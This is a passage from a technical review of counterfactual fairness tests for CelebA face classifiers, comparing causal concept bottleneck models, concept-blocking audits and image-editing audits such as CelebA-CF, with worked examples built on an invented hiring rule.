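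The procedure can be checked only on networks whose true graph is already known. One of these, Sachs, has 17 connections among proteins and related molecules in human cells. The search alone made 17 mistakes on it, and the language model reduced them to 7. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 connections, there were 22 mistakes with or without the language model. A flat graph would have had 23 mistakes on Sachs and 117 on Hailfinder. In later trials with GPT-5, mistakes on Sachs fell to about 3. Nobody has a true graph of facial traits, so no comparable score exists for CelebA. In the invented crowd, the direction of a single arrow mattered, since an arrow from attractiveness to makeup raised the effect of attractiveness on hiring from 15 points to 17.

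De Felice and colleagues do not state whether they learned the hiring graph with this procedure or supplied it themselves. They caption their diagram as a subset of "introduced causal relationships", which suggests that they drew at least the arrows around Qualified by hand. But "introduced" could also refer to the relationships that the logical rules created in the labels. They also used local documents for CelebA, which shows that they ran the automatic procedure on some version of the dataset.

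The difference would matter if the search had connected Attractive to Pointy Nose, since the two may well be correlated in CelebA. If a language model then oriented the line from Attractive to Pointy Nose, it would open a second route to the decision, and fixing Qualified would no longer block every route. The test result indicates that the graph in use had no such second route, regardless of how it was drawn.

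### Measuring the effect before and after the block

The test has two measurements. The first is the ordinary causal concept effect of Attractive, A, on the predicted hiring decision f. For the second, the tester fixes Qualified, Q, at some value q and switches Attractive again:

$$CaCE_{q} = E[f \mid do(A = 1, Q = q)] - E[f \mid do(A = 0, Q = q)]$$

Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. It is the influence attractiveness still has when it cannot act through Qualified. Other researchers had already tried the same blocking step on a graph learned from CelebA's labels.

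De Felice and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points. Their results for three of the flat models appear below, in percentage points, with margins of two standard errors. The linear CBM computes the decision from a weighted sum of the concepts, and the nonlinear CBM uses a small network for that step.

| Model | Effect of Attractive before | Effect after fixing Qualified |
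|---|---|---|
| Linear CBM | 12.3 ± 1.1 | 21.9 ± 1.3 |
| Nonlinear CBM | 12.5 ± 3.1 | 11.8 ± 6.5 |
| Stochastic CBM (SCBM) | 30.9 ± 4.1 | 14.8 ± 3.6 |

After the intervention, the effect of attractiveness fell to 0.0 in C2BM but not in any of the other models compared, which included the concept embedding model.

The rise in the linear CBM and the fall in the SCBM are both much larger than their margins. The nonlinear CBM shows no detectable change. Its margin of 6.5 points after the intervention means that the five runs typically differed from their average by about 7 points, so two people who trained this model on the same data could reach quite different conclusions about how much attractiveness still mattered. A margin of two standard errors is also slightly too narrow for five runs, since a conventional 95 percent interval would be about 40 percent wider.

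### How blocking can make the effect larger

It seems odd that closing a route from attractiveness to hiring should nearly double the effect of attractiveness, as it did in the linear CBM. The explanation lies in how such a model converts a sum into a probability. Take an invented flat model that computes

$$z = -7 + \text{Attractive} + 4 \cdot \text{Qualified} + 3 \cdot \text{Pointy Nose}, \qquad \Pr[\text{hire}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

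Suppose that 60 percent of applicants are Qualified, 28 percent have pointy noses, and the two attributes are independent. Attractiveness adds 1 to z for every applicant, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting value of z.

| Qualified | Pointy Nose | Share of applicants | Chance of hire, attractive | Chance of hire, not attractive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
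| 1 | 1 | 16.8% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 43.2% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 28.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

Attractiveness has an average effect of 7.4 points across all applicants. If a tester fixes Qualified at 1, everyone moves into the first two rows, where the outcome is less certain and one extra unit changes it more, so the effect rises to 11.6 points. If the tester fixes Qualified at 0, everyone moves into the last two rows, where the model rejects almost everybody, and the effect drops to 0.9 points. The weight on Attractive is 1 in all three cases.

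The choice of value can therefore determine whether a flat model's bias appears to get worse or nearly disappear, and De Felice and colleagues do not report which value they used. The results suggest it was 1. With Qualified at 0, the rule rejects every applicant, so a model that had learned the rule reasonably well would give everyone a low chance of being hired, and an effect of 21.9 points would be unlikely. This is not certain, because switching Attractive on while Qualified is 0 produces the combination that never occurs in correctly labelled data, and a model's output for it could be almost anything. The researchers have released their code, so the test would be easy to rerun with both values, and a table showing both results would be more informative than the published one.

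### Three kinds of starting value

The "before" column also needs careful reading, because the same do-intervention leads to different calculations in different models. For example, an applicant from the first row who has a pointy nose, is attractive and wears no makeup is Qualified only because of being attractive. In the flat model, setting Attractive to 0 leaves Qualified at 1, and the chance of being hired falls from 73 percent to 50 percent. If Qualified changed as well, as the manager's rule requires, z would drop to −4 and the chance to about 2 percent. The flat model therefore shows a loss of 23 points, while the full loss is 71.

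A flat model could score 0.0 in both columns while copying the manager's bias perfectly. Should be Hired depends only on Qualified and Pointy Nose, so a flat model that learned the rule exactly would put no weight on Attractive in its last step, and switching Attractive would not change its decisions. The model would still recognise from the photograph which applicants the manager considers Qualified, and would still reject the others.

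The linear and nonlinear CBMs scored about 12 points, so they evidently did use it, probably because they had to work with uncertain predictions. When a model is uncertain whether a nose is pointy or a face counts as Qualified, the Attractive value provides some additional evidence, and training rewards the model for using it.

In an SCBM, setting Attractive also shifts the concepts that correlate with it. Qualified must be one of these, since every attractive face has that label. This probably explains why the SCBM started with by far the largest effect of the three, 30.9 points. Fixing Qualified removes that contribution, but Attractive can still affect the decision directly and by shifting other correlated concepts, which is consistent with the remaining 14.8 points.

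C2BM's starting value differs in kind from the other models' because C2BM recomputes Qualified from its parents. Of the models' starting values, it is the closest in kind to the total effect that the rule defines. The natural comparison is with the rule's own causal concept effect, which can be computed from the labels. The published table lists only the models' effects, so it does not show how close any of them came to the rule's effect.

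### Why C2BM scores exactly zero

The zero follows from the hiring graph in a few lines. With Qualified set to q, C2BM computes the decision for a photograph x as

$$f = \sigma\big(\theta_Q(x)\, q + \theta_N(x)\, N\big)$$

where N is the value of Pointy Nose. The tester then switches Attractive from 0 to 1. The value q stays put because the tester has fixed it. N stays the same because no arrow leads from Attractive to Pointy Nose, and both weights stay the same because they come from the photograph, which nobody has edited. Every quantity in the formula is unchanged, so f is unchanged.

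This argument does not depend on training. A C2BM with random weights would also score 0.0, as would one that had learned to hire people for smiling, provided no arrow led from Attractive to Smiling. The experiment confirms that the researchers built the model as they intended and that the graph had no overlooked path bypassing Qualified. It could not have revealed anything new about faces or the hiring decisions, because the score would have been 0.0 on any dataset.

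The result is still stronger than an ordinary average of zero, which can occur when gains and losses cancel out. In C2BM the difference is zero for each person, as counterfactual fairness requires, at least with respect to the value of the Attractive concept.

How much we can conclude from the zero depends on whether the graph is right. De Felice and colleagues present an experiment with damaged graphs as reassuring, but it also suggests that accuracy may not reveal a wrong graph. They randomly reversed, added or removed arrows in the graphs of five networks, then retrained C2BM and measured its accuracy. On a car insurance network, accuracy was 67.2 percent whether they altered 5 percent of the arrows or all of them. On the weather network, it fell from 74.0 to 72.4 percent, which is within the margin of error. They also proved that C2BM can in principle approximate any relationship between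 photographs and decisions, whatever its graph, because the variable weights can make up for missing or misplaced arrows.

C2BM can predict accurately even when its graph is missing an arrow. This is a strength for prediction, but it means that good accuracy in a fairness test is no evidence that the graph is correct. For example, a manager might favour attractive applicants directly, in addition to applying the rule for Qualified, and a modeller might leave out the arrow for that direct effect. C2BM could still reproduce the manager's decisions well by reading attractiveness from the photograph, and it would still score 0.0 after the block. The experimenters can avoid this mistake in the invented scenario because they wrote the rule and know that no such arrow exists, but they would not know this about a real manager.

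### The case for a built-in guarantee

De Felice and colleagues argue that a model should let people remove an unfair influence, and that intervening on a single concept in a flat model cannot do this. In C2BM, an intervention can "fully override the effects of parent nodes". They regard this override as a way to enforce fairness and as the purpose of the design.

A guarantee can still be useful when it follows from how the model was built. An employer who discovered that Qualified encoded a manager's taste could hold that one value constant and be sure the bias is blocked for every future applicant, without retraining the model or measuring the effect on each new group of faces.

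A flat model can achieve something similar with more effort. In the hiring test, twelve concepts feed into its decision: the eleven original attributes and Qualified. Fixing all of them except Pointy Nose would leave the nose as the only concept that could still change the outcome. In C2BM, one setting replaces those eleven, and the graph shows which one to choose. Both advantages depend on having the right graph.

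The paper's experiment with coloured digits is better evidence that a causal graph helps, because its outcome was not settled in advance. The models had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. In the training images every odd digit was green and the even digits were red or blue. In the test images the even digits were green instead. The automatic search connected colour with oddness because the two were correlated in the training data, and the language model deleted the connection. All the models, including C2BM, still did badly when they worked from the test images alone, since their encoders had learned the misleading colours. But when De Felice and colleagues supplied the true digit, C2BM's accuracy rose to about 90 percent, the largest improvement of any model. The flat models had kept their connection from colour to the answer, so the wrong colour still distorted their predictions.

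This experiment checks C2BM's answers against held-out correct answers. The hiring test measures only how much the decision changes when a tester switches Attractive, not whether the decision is good.

### How well the models predict the hiring decision

De Felice and colleagues do not report how accurately any of the models predicted Should be Hired, either before or after they fixed Qualified. The 74.7 percent accuracy they report for C2BM on CelebA is for a separate task, predicting Mouth Slightly Open, on which the linear CBM scored 71.1 percent and a standard network without concepts scored 75.0 percent. The models for that task also used a different set of concepts, which included Big Lips but left out Pointy Nose, Young and both derived attributes. The result shows that a model can use a causal graph on CelebA without losing much accuracy, but it gives little indication of how well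 C2BM learned the manager's rule.

The missing numbers would help to interpret the zero, because a model can reach it either by hiring everyone with a pointy nose or by hiring nobody. In the invented crowd, a perfect copy of the manager's rule would agree with the manager on about 94 percent of applicants with Qualified fixed at 1, and about 78 percent with it fixed at 0. The role requires a pointy nose, and judged by that requirement, the same copy would be right about every applicant with Qualified at 1 but only 72 percent of them with it at 0.

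Accuracy also matters because fixing Qualified at 1 leaves the nose as the only legitimate ground for the decision, and noses are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues' network classified Pointy Nose correctly in only 72 percent of test images, and answering "not pointy" for every applicant in the invented crowd would be right just as often. A C2BM with a similar error rate would treat applicants the same whichever way a tester set Attractive, but it would still turn away many people whose noses qualified them for the part.

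## The same test on a causal graph learned from CelebA's own labels

CelebA has no written rules connecting traits such as smiling, makeup and lipstick, so a tester who wants to block a path between them first needs a graph of those traits. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, built a classifier that learns this graph while it learns to label faces, and ran the blocking test on it. Their 2024 preprint, *Causal Concept Embedding Models*, reported the same CelebA results under the model's earlier name. The final version adds a fourth dataset.

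The model uses twelve variables. Ten are standard CelebA attributes: Smiling, Attractive, Mouth Slightly Open, High Cheekbones, Wearing Lipstick, Heavy Makeup, Male, Wavy Hair, Big Lips and Oval Face. The other two, Makeup and Fem_Model, are not among the dataset's forty labels, and the paper does not define them. They may be derived attributes like Qualified.

### How the model learns its graph

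A causal concept graph model keeps two copies of each variable. It predicts the first copy directly from the photograph and the second from the first copies of the other eleven variables. Any variable can therefore be a cause or an effect of any other, and a table of weights records the strength of each of the 132 possible arrows. After training, the model follows the remaining arrows in order from the variables without parents to the final label.

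Each weight starts from a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about label i that remains once label j is known:

$$a_{ij} = -\sum_{b,c} p(v_i = b, v_j = c)\,\log p(v_i = b \mid v_j = c)$$

Dominici and colleagues chose this measure because it can differ between the two directions. Suppose 50 of 100 faces wear lipstick, and 40 of those 50 but none of the others wear heavy makeup. Knowing about the lipstick leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty about makeup, while knowing about the makeup leaves 0.39 bits about lipstick. But this gap always equals the difference between the two labels' own entropies, which depend only on how evenly each label divides the faces, so it gives no information about which trait causes the other.

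The scale is also odd, because conditional entropy is 0 when label j fully determines label i and highest when label j gives no information about it. If it were used as a weight exactly as printed, the least informative arrows would start out the strongest. Training then adjusts the weights, so this does not necessarily determine the result.

Two devices simplify the graph. The model sets every weight below a threshold γ to zero, where γ starts at 0.1 and changes during training. A penalty also discourages loops:

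$$L_2(A) = \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k}\,A \cdot A\big)^k\Big) - k$$

Here A is the table of surviving weights, A · A contains the square of each weight, k is the number of variables, and β is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of the resulting table, and it exceeds k only if some chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. For two variables joined by arrows with weights a and b, the penalty is a²b²/2, which is zero only when one of the arrows is gone. If a loop remains after training, the researchers delete its weakest arrow.

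Beyond this, an arrow survives because it helps to predict labels, which again does little to settle its direction.

For comparison, Dominici and colleagues trained a second version with a fixed graph, which the search algorithm GRaSP had found in the labels beforehand. They also gave both versions a small training reward for large causal concept effects, so that the models would respond strongly to interventions. This matters for an audit because the reward encourages the same quantity that the audit measures.

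### How much effect remains after blocking

To test the blocking, Dominici and colleagues picked a random pair of variables joined by an arrow, fixed the child, switched the parent, and measured the change in the final label. They report the residual causal effect:

$$\text{Residual} = \frac{CaCE \text{ after blocking}}{CaCE \text{ before blocking}} \times 100\%$$

A residual of 0 percent means blocking removed the whole effect, and one above 100 percent means the effect grew. The table shows the CelebA results, with effects in percentage points. Label accuracy is the average over all twelve variables.

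| Model | Label accuracy | Effect before | Effect after | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 79.6% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| CBM | 79.0% | 5.58 | 5.46 | 97.8% |
| CEM | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 106.0% |
| Graph model, learned graph | 78.2% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Graph model, GRaSP graph | 78.4% | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The graph models cost about a point of accuracy. Their zeros follow from their structure, as C2BM's did in the hiring test.

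The residual is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the original effect was. In the model with the learned graph, the parent's effect before blocking was only 0.04 points, with a margin of 0.07, so there was almost nothing to remove. When the researchers retrained that model without the reward for large effects, the starting effect was 0.00, and the residual would have been zero divided by zero. The same model had much stronger connections elsewhere, the largest averaging about 8 points, and one of those would have made a better test. The GRaSP version is more informative because blocking removed a small but measurable effect.

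The CEM's apparent increase is also doubtful. Its effect was 1.00 ± 0.45 percentage points before blocking and 1.06 ± 0.50 after. The published residual is the ratio of the two, 106.00 ± 0.50 percent, but the 0.50 is the margin of the effect after blocking, copied over unchanged, so it understates the ratio's uncertainty. The CBM's margin has the same problem. Both models clearly kept most of their effect, but these figures can't establish that blocking increased the CEM's effect.

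Dominici and colleagues do not name the pair of traits they tested on CelebA. They describe the block variously as fixing one child of the parent, all of its children, or all of its descendants. Fixing one child is enough only if every route from the parent to the final label passes through it. The experiment shows that the parent's effect on the final label can be blocked in these models, but it does not measure discrimination based on any particular trait, which the hiring test at least tried to do.

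### Two graphs from the same labels

The researchers summarised each graph as logical rules by listing the model's most frequent prediction for every combination of values of a variable's parents. Some of the rules are below.

| Attribute | Learned during training | Found by GRaSP |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup | Smiling AND High Cheekbones | Wearing Lipstick AND (Attractive OR Oval Face) |
| Attractive | Heavy Makeup | Wearing Lipstick |
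| Wearing Lipstick | Attractive | no parents |
| Male | NOT Wearing Lipstick AND NOT Heavy Makeup | NOT Wearing Lipstick AND NOT Heavy Makeup |

In the learned graph, a smile and high cheekbones lead to makeup, makeup leads to attractiveness, and attractiveness leads to lipstick. In the graph from GRaSP, lipstick leads to attractiveness instead. Both graphs came from the same dataset, and the models that use them are equally accurate within their margins of error.

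The direction of the arrow matters when someone bases a decision on these traits. In the hiring scenario, lipstick is one of the manager's criteria, and the 15-point effect of attractiveness assumed that changing attractiveness doesn't change lipstick. If the learned arrow from Attractive to Wearing Lipstick is right, and applicants who now fit its rule would keep following it, then making the 100 attractive applicants with pointy noses who wear both makeup and lipstick unattractive would also remove their lipstick. Under do(Attractive = 0), the manager would hire 30 people instead of 130, and the effect would rise to 25 points.

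The effect of lipstick depends even more on the graph. If lipstick doesn't influence attractiveness, as in the learned graph, the manager hires 220 applicants when everybody wears lipstick and 190 when nobody does, an effect of 3 points. If lipstick makes faces attractive, as in GRaSP's graph, the manager hires 270 and 70, an effect of 20 points.

Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that training on the same data can produce different graphs. They consider this acceptable because a classifier can reach its answers in many ways, and there is no single correct graph of its reasoning. Users can inspect several trained models and adopt the one that best meets their requirements, such as fairness. Choosing a model this way is sensible if the requirement concerns the model's behaviour, but it also lets an employer easily retrain until the graph has no arrow from the sensitive trait, even though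 the decisions have hardly changed.

### Causal transparency and causal reliability

A model is causally transparent if its users can follow how its variables influence one another and answer "what if" questions about its output. De Felice and colleagues call a model causally reliable if the structure of its decision process also matches real-world causes. Pietro Barbiero and Alberto Termine co-wrote both papers, which both emphasize this distinction.

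Dominici and colleagues describe a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attack risk from smoking. A doctor could follow every step, and the predictions might be good, but smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse. De Felice and colleagues make the same point with their coloured digits, where a model that visibly uses colour to decide whether a digit is odd is transparent but unreliable.

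Concept graph models aim only for transparency. De Felice and colleagues criticise them for capturing associations rather than causes, and built C2BM to capture causes. Dominici and colleagues reply, in effect, that a designer may want a model that departs from the world where the world is biased. They also argue that transparency is enough to establish whether a model is fair, including in the counterfactual sense. In their example, a model uses gender to predict income and income to predict the risk of a heart attack. A user can see the arrow from gender to income and delete it.

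That works when the model's graph contains the unfair influence, but it can fail when the influence is missing. In both CelebA graphs, the rule for Male uses the absence of lipstick and makeup, so Male comes after those traits and changing it doesn't change them. Suppose an employer hires only people who wear lipstick. Setting Male to 0 or 1 in the model never changes the decision, so the hiring rule passes the test for sex discrimination even though it rejects nearly every man.

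A person's sex influences whether they wear lipstick, so a test of counterfactual fairness has to let lipstick change along with sex. If the classifier is transparent, a tester can determine what switching a value does inside it. To conclude anything about how a person might have been different, the tester also needs a causal graph whose arrows point from cause to effect.

### What should change when one concept changes

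The designs disagree about what should happen to the other concepts when a tester sets one of them. In a flat CBM, nothing else changes. In a causal graph, only the descendants of the chosen concept change. An SCBM changes every concept that correlates with it. If the chosen concept i has mean score $\mu_i$ and the tester sets its score to s, the expected score of another concept j becomes

$$\mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(s - \mu_i)$$

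where $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two scores and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of the first. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) belongs with the SCBM here, since its realignment step also updates related concepts after an expert corrects one.

The table shows what tends to happen when a tester sets Wearing Lipstick to 1 for a face without lipstick that a model classifies as male and unattractive.

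| Model | Attractive | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Flat CBM | unchanged | unchanged |
| Graph model, learned graph | unchanged | changes to no |
| Graph model, GRaSP graph | changes to yes | changes to no |
| SCBM | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |

Only the flat CBM correctly leaves Male unchanged, but only because it never changes any other concept. In a similar example from Dominici and colleagues, setting Wearing Lipstick to 1 for a smiling face without makeup made their model also switch on Attractive and Heavy Makeup. This fits GRaSP's graph but not the learned one, where both traits come before lipstick. GRaSP's printed rules also predict an oval face for this person, but the model did not produce one. The rules are only summaries, and the photograph can override them.

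An arrow from lipstick to sex makes more sense when an expert is correcting the model. If the expert confirms that a person is wearing lipstick, that person is probably a woman, so it is sound to lower the probability of Male. Corrections can use the correlation in either direction, to infer sex from lipstick or lipstick from sex. But a do-intervention that sets lipstick to a false value gives no evidence about the person's sex, because the tester made the value up.

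The experiments in both papers measure how much correcting some concepts improves the others. Dominici and colleagues distorted the CelebA images so that the models made more mistakes, corrected concepts one after another, and measured accuracy on the labels they had not corrected. After seven corrections, the graph model had gained about 15 percentage points. The CBM and CEM achieved a similar gain only after every concept had been corrected. De Felice and colleagues likewise found that C2BM needed fewer corrections than other models to improve its later concepts. A model can make these gains even if its arrows point the wrong way, as long as the traits occur together, so the gains are weak evidence that it would respond correctly to a counterfactual.

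### Combining the photograph with the graph

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) presents CNPC, a model that combines a person's photograph with a causal graph to predict how changing one of their traits would affect the others. Both are needed because the photograph doesn't show the effects of the change, and the graph describes those effects only for people in general.

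One part of CNPC is a network that predicts each attribute from the image. When a user sets an attribute, the network's other predictions stay as they were. The other part is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities from a given causal graph. It works out how common each combination of attributes would be if everybody had the chosen value. CNPC multiplies the two distributions together, each raised to a power:

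$$P(a) \propto P_{\text{network}}(a)^{1-\alpha}\; P_{\text{circuit}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

Here a is a combination of attributes and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the circuit. Suppose a user sets Attractive to 1, the network gives this face a 20 percent chance of wearing lipstick, and the circuit gives 70 percent for faces in general under the intervention. CNPC's estimate for lipstick is then about 33 percent with α = 0.3 and about 65 percent with α = 0.9. The product is an approximation, because an exact answer would require a model of how the photograph would look after the intervention.

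Chen and Zhao tested CNPC on faces using the five most evenly divided CelebA attributes (Attractive, Mouth Slightly Open, Smiling, Wearing Lipstick and High Cheekbones). They drew the causal graph by hand and made each of the 32 possible combinations a class. On ordinary photographs, CNPC, C2BM, the SCBM, the CEM and the basic CBM performed about equally well, with C2BM slightly ahead. On photographs turned upside down, average accuracy on individual attributes fell from over 85 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing for evenly divided attributes. After two attributes were corrected on these inverted photographs, CNPC led the next-best model by 24 percent.

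CNPC achieved this lead with α at 0.9, relying mostly on the circuit. That is reasonable for classifying an unreadable photograph but would be questionable for answering a counterfactual about one applicant, because the model would predict whether that person wears lipstick mainly from how often attractive celebrities do. On ordinary CelebA photographs, accuracy was highest with α at 0.3.

The experiment contained no hiring decision or other biased rule. Chen and Zhao also set attributes only to their true values, but a fairness test needs to set them to false ones. The circuit can compute exact counterfactuals over the attributes in its graph, but Chen and Zhao leave combining those answers with a photograph to future work.

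## Editing the photograph instead of the concept

Researchers can test a classifier that has no concepts to block by editing the photograph. An image generator produces the same face with one trait altered, the unmodified classifier labels both versions, and the researcher compares the labels. If the classifier labels a woman blond, but labels her not blond after an edit gives her a man's features, its prediction of hair colour depends on sex.

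Editing the photograph moves the difficulty from the classifier to the image editor. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) frames the question as what a model would do if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. For counterfactual fairness, however, the editor also has to change whatever that attribute causes, and a generator learns from photographs only which attributes occur together, not which ones cause others.

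### Moving a face through a generator

Goyal and colleagues' test with blond hair already used an editing network in this way. In the same year, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues tested a smile classifier in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019). They edited faces with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce faces that a second network cannot tell from real photographs.

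The generator turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code, into a face. Denton and colleagues trained another network to estimate the code behind a given photograph. For each trait, they estimated codes for 800 CelebA faces with the trait and 800 without it, and fitted the flat boundary that best separated the two sets. The direction d at right angles to this boundary leads from faces without the trait to faces with it, so adding a multiple of d to any code z gradually adds or removes the trait. Their main score is the average change in the classifier's output f, where G is the generator:

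$$S = E[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))]$$

Both faces are artificial, because the researchers drew the codes at random. They also counted how often the prediction changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and how often it changed back.

The classifier was 89.3 percent accurate on real photographs, but it labelled 19.0 percent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3 percent of those without heavy makeup. This comparison doesn't show whether makeup caused the extra errors, because the two groups differ in many other ways. When Denton and colleagues varied traits such as makeup, age, hair colour and beard stubble one at a time, some predictions changed even though the mouth looked the same before and after the edit. The average output changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and the effect was larger for faces on which the classifier had low confidence.

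Adding makeup sometimes also removed a beard or changed the hair, so a changed prediction might have come from the missing beard rather than the makeup. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which differences they notice between the two images, but left that study for future work. They also warned against interpreting the edits causally. An older face from this generator often has different hair, but the generator hasn't learned that either change causes the other.

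The researchers chose not to edit the Male attribute. CelebA records it as yes or no, the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of gender expression, and the edited faces would have presented stereotypes as what men and women look like. The study offered no way to reduce the biases it found.

### Putting a causal graph into the editor

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built an editor around a causal graph. The user draws the graph, and the editor, called ImageCFGen, estimates from the labels how strongly each attribute affects the ones it points to. It then follows the same three steps as the calculation for John's hiring score. An encoder E turns the photograph x and its attributes a into a latent code, which stands for everything else about the face. Once the user has changed an attribute, the graph updates the attributes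 that depend on it, and the generator G draws a face from the old code and the new attributes $a_c$:

$$x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)$$

ImageCFGen doesn't reproduce photographs perfectly, so Dash and colleagues compared each edited face with $G(E(x, a), a)$, the same face redrawn with its attributes unchanged. Any blurring then affects both images.

One test of a classifier that predicts CelebA's Attractive label used edited versions of 10,000 test photographs. Its bias score is the share of faces whose predicted label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose predicted label changed to "not attractive". For comparison, the test also used brightened images and images flipped left to right.

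| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Black hair only | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Mirrored image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |

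Brightening changed more labels than any other edit, so the direction of the changes is a better sign of bias than their number. When the hair was black or brown, nearly all the labels that pale skin changed became "attractive", whereas brightening changed labels equally in both directions. The classifier was therefore probably not reacting only to a lighter picture.

The brightness row, however, shows a weakness in the score. Changing the brightness changed the label of nearly one face in five, yet brightness scored almost exactly zero. Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with a score of zero is counterfactually fair. If a sensitive trait had produced the same result, the classifier would have treated all those people unfairly, and the score would not have shown it.

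The causal graph made no difference to these results, since the researchers assumed that hair colour, paleness and bangs don't affect one another. It mattered in a further test on age, where they drew arrows from Young to Gray Hair, Eyeglasses and Receding Hairline, so making a face older could also turn its hair grey or give it glasses. The bias score was −0.136 for making faces older and 0.087 for making them younger. Like Denton and colleagues, they did not change Male, because they saw no way to draw its arrows without building social conventions into the graph.

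To reduce the bias, Dash and colleagues trained the classifier further with a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs for the redrawn and the edited face. The score for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and the score for brown hair and pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

They also showed people ten pairs of faces, each with one redrawn and one edited image, and asked them to pick the edited one. The 66 respondents averaged 5.15 correct answers, about what guessing would give. The edited faces therefore looked no more artificial than the redrawn ones, but people could have missed the edit even if it had changed several traits at once.

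### CelebA-CF: 230 faces with the sex changed

Later researchers could use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step and can follow written instructions. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used one called InstructPix2Pix to build CelebA-CF, a set of real test photographs paired with edited versions. They edited sex, by which they meant visible physical characteristics rather than identity, using the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman".

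The researchers began with 720 pairs, balanced between women and men and between blond and other hair. Five people then marked each pair as correct or incorrect. Their guidelines listed nine features that an edit could change: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. The researchers added makeup to the list, although it isn't a sex characteristic, because InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it when turning women into men and they didn't want to lose those pairs. They kept the 230 pairs that at least three of the five people marked as correct.

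Five other people checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the sex had changed correctly in 96.5 percent of them, and blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0 percent. The researchers limited this check to three traits partly because they considered others, such as a big nose, too subjective.

The edits failed more often on photographs of men. According to the appendices in a 2026 version of the paper, the filter removed 80 percent of the pairs that started from a man's photograph and 57 percent of those that started from a woman's. About two thirds of the remaining pairs therefore start from a woman's photograph and change her into a man, and the men whose photographs remain are those whose faces InstructPix2Pix edited well.

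Jung and colleagues tested classifiers that decide whether a person has blond hair. They measured counterfactual fairness by the counterfactual disparity, the share of pairs in which a real photograph and its edited version get different labels. Unlike the bias score of Dash and colleagues, this measure counts every change of label, so opposite changes can't cancel out. But because only one image in each pair is edited, a classifier that reacts to traces of the editing would also appear biased. Redrawing the original face with the same editor, as Dash and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

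Group fairness compares people who actually exist. The version used here, equalized odds, requires the classifier to perform equally well for both sexes among people with the same true label. If Y is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and A the sex, the gap is

$$\max_{y, y'} \big|\Pr[\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 0, Y = y] - \Pr[\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 1, Y = y]\big|$$

For example, if a classifier recognises blond hair in 90 percent of blond women and 60 percent of blond men, the gap is at least 30 points. The researchers measured the gap on CelebA's unedited test photographs.

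### How a classifier can pass one test and fail the other

A classifier with ordinary training had a counterfactual disparity of 10.3 percent and a group gap of 47.1 points. The group gap is probably large because CelebA has few blond men. Jung and colleagues then used counterfactual pairing, which penalises a classifier during training when its outputs for a photograph and its edited copy differ. The disparity fell to 2.5 percent, or about six of the 230 pairs, but the group gap rose to 51.0 points.

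For example, suppose 80 of 100 blond women and 20 of 100 blond men have long hair. A classifier recognises blond hair on everyone with long hair, but on only half of those with short hair, say the half with better lighting.

| | Long hair | Short hair | Recognised as blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 80 | 20 | 80 + 10 = 90 |
| Blond men | 20 | 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 |

Now suppose an image editor changes the sex of everyone in the photographs but leaves their hair and the lighting unchanged. No prediction changes, so the counterfactual disparity is zero. The gap between men and women is still 30 points, because blond men have short hair more often than blond women and the classifier is worse at recognising short blond hair.

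The reverse can also happen. Suppose a different classifier recognises blond hair only on long-haired women and short-haired men. It classifies 80 of the women and 80 of the men correctly, so its error rates are the same for both sexes. But changing someone's sex without changing their hair reverses the prediction every time.

Jung and colleagues prove a limit on the gap for the case where a classifier is counterfactually fair. Let G be a trait, such as hair length, that is correlated with sex but not caused by it. For any labels y and y′,

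$$\big|\Pr[\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 0, Y = y] - \Pr[\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 1, Y = y]\big| \le \sum_{X_Y} \Pr[X_Y \mid Y = y]\, \max_{X_G, X_G'} d(X_G, X_G')$$

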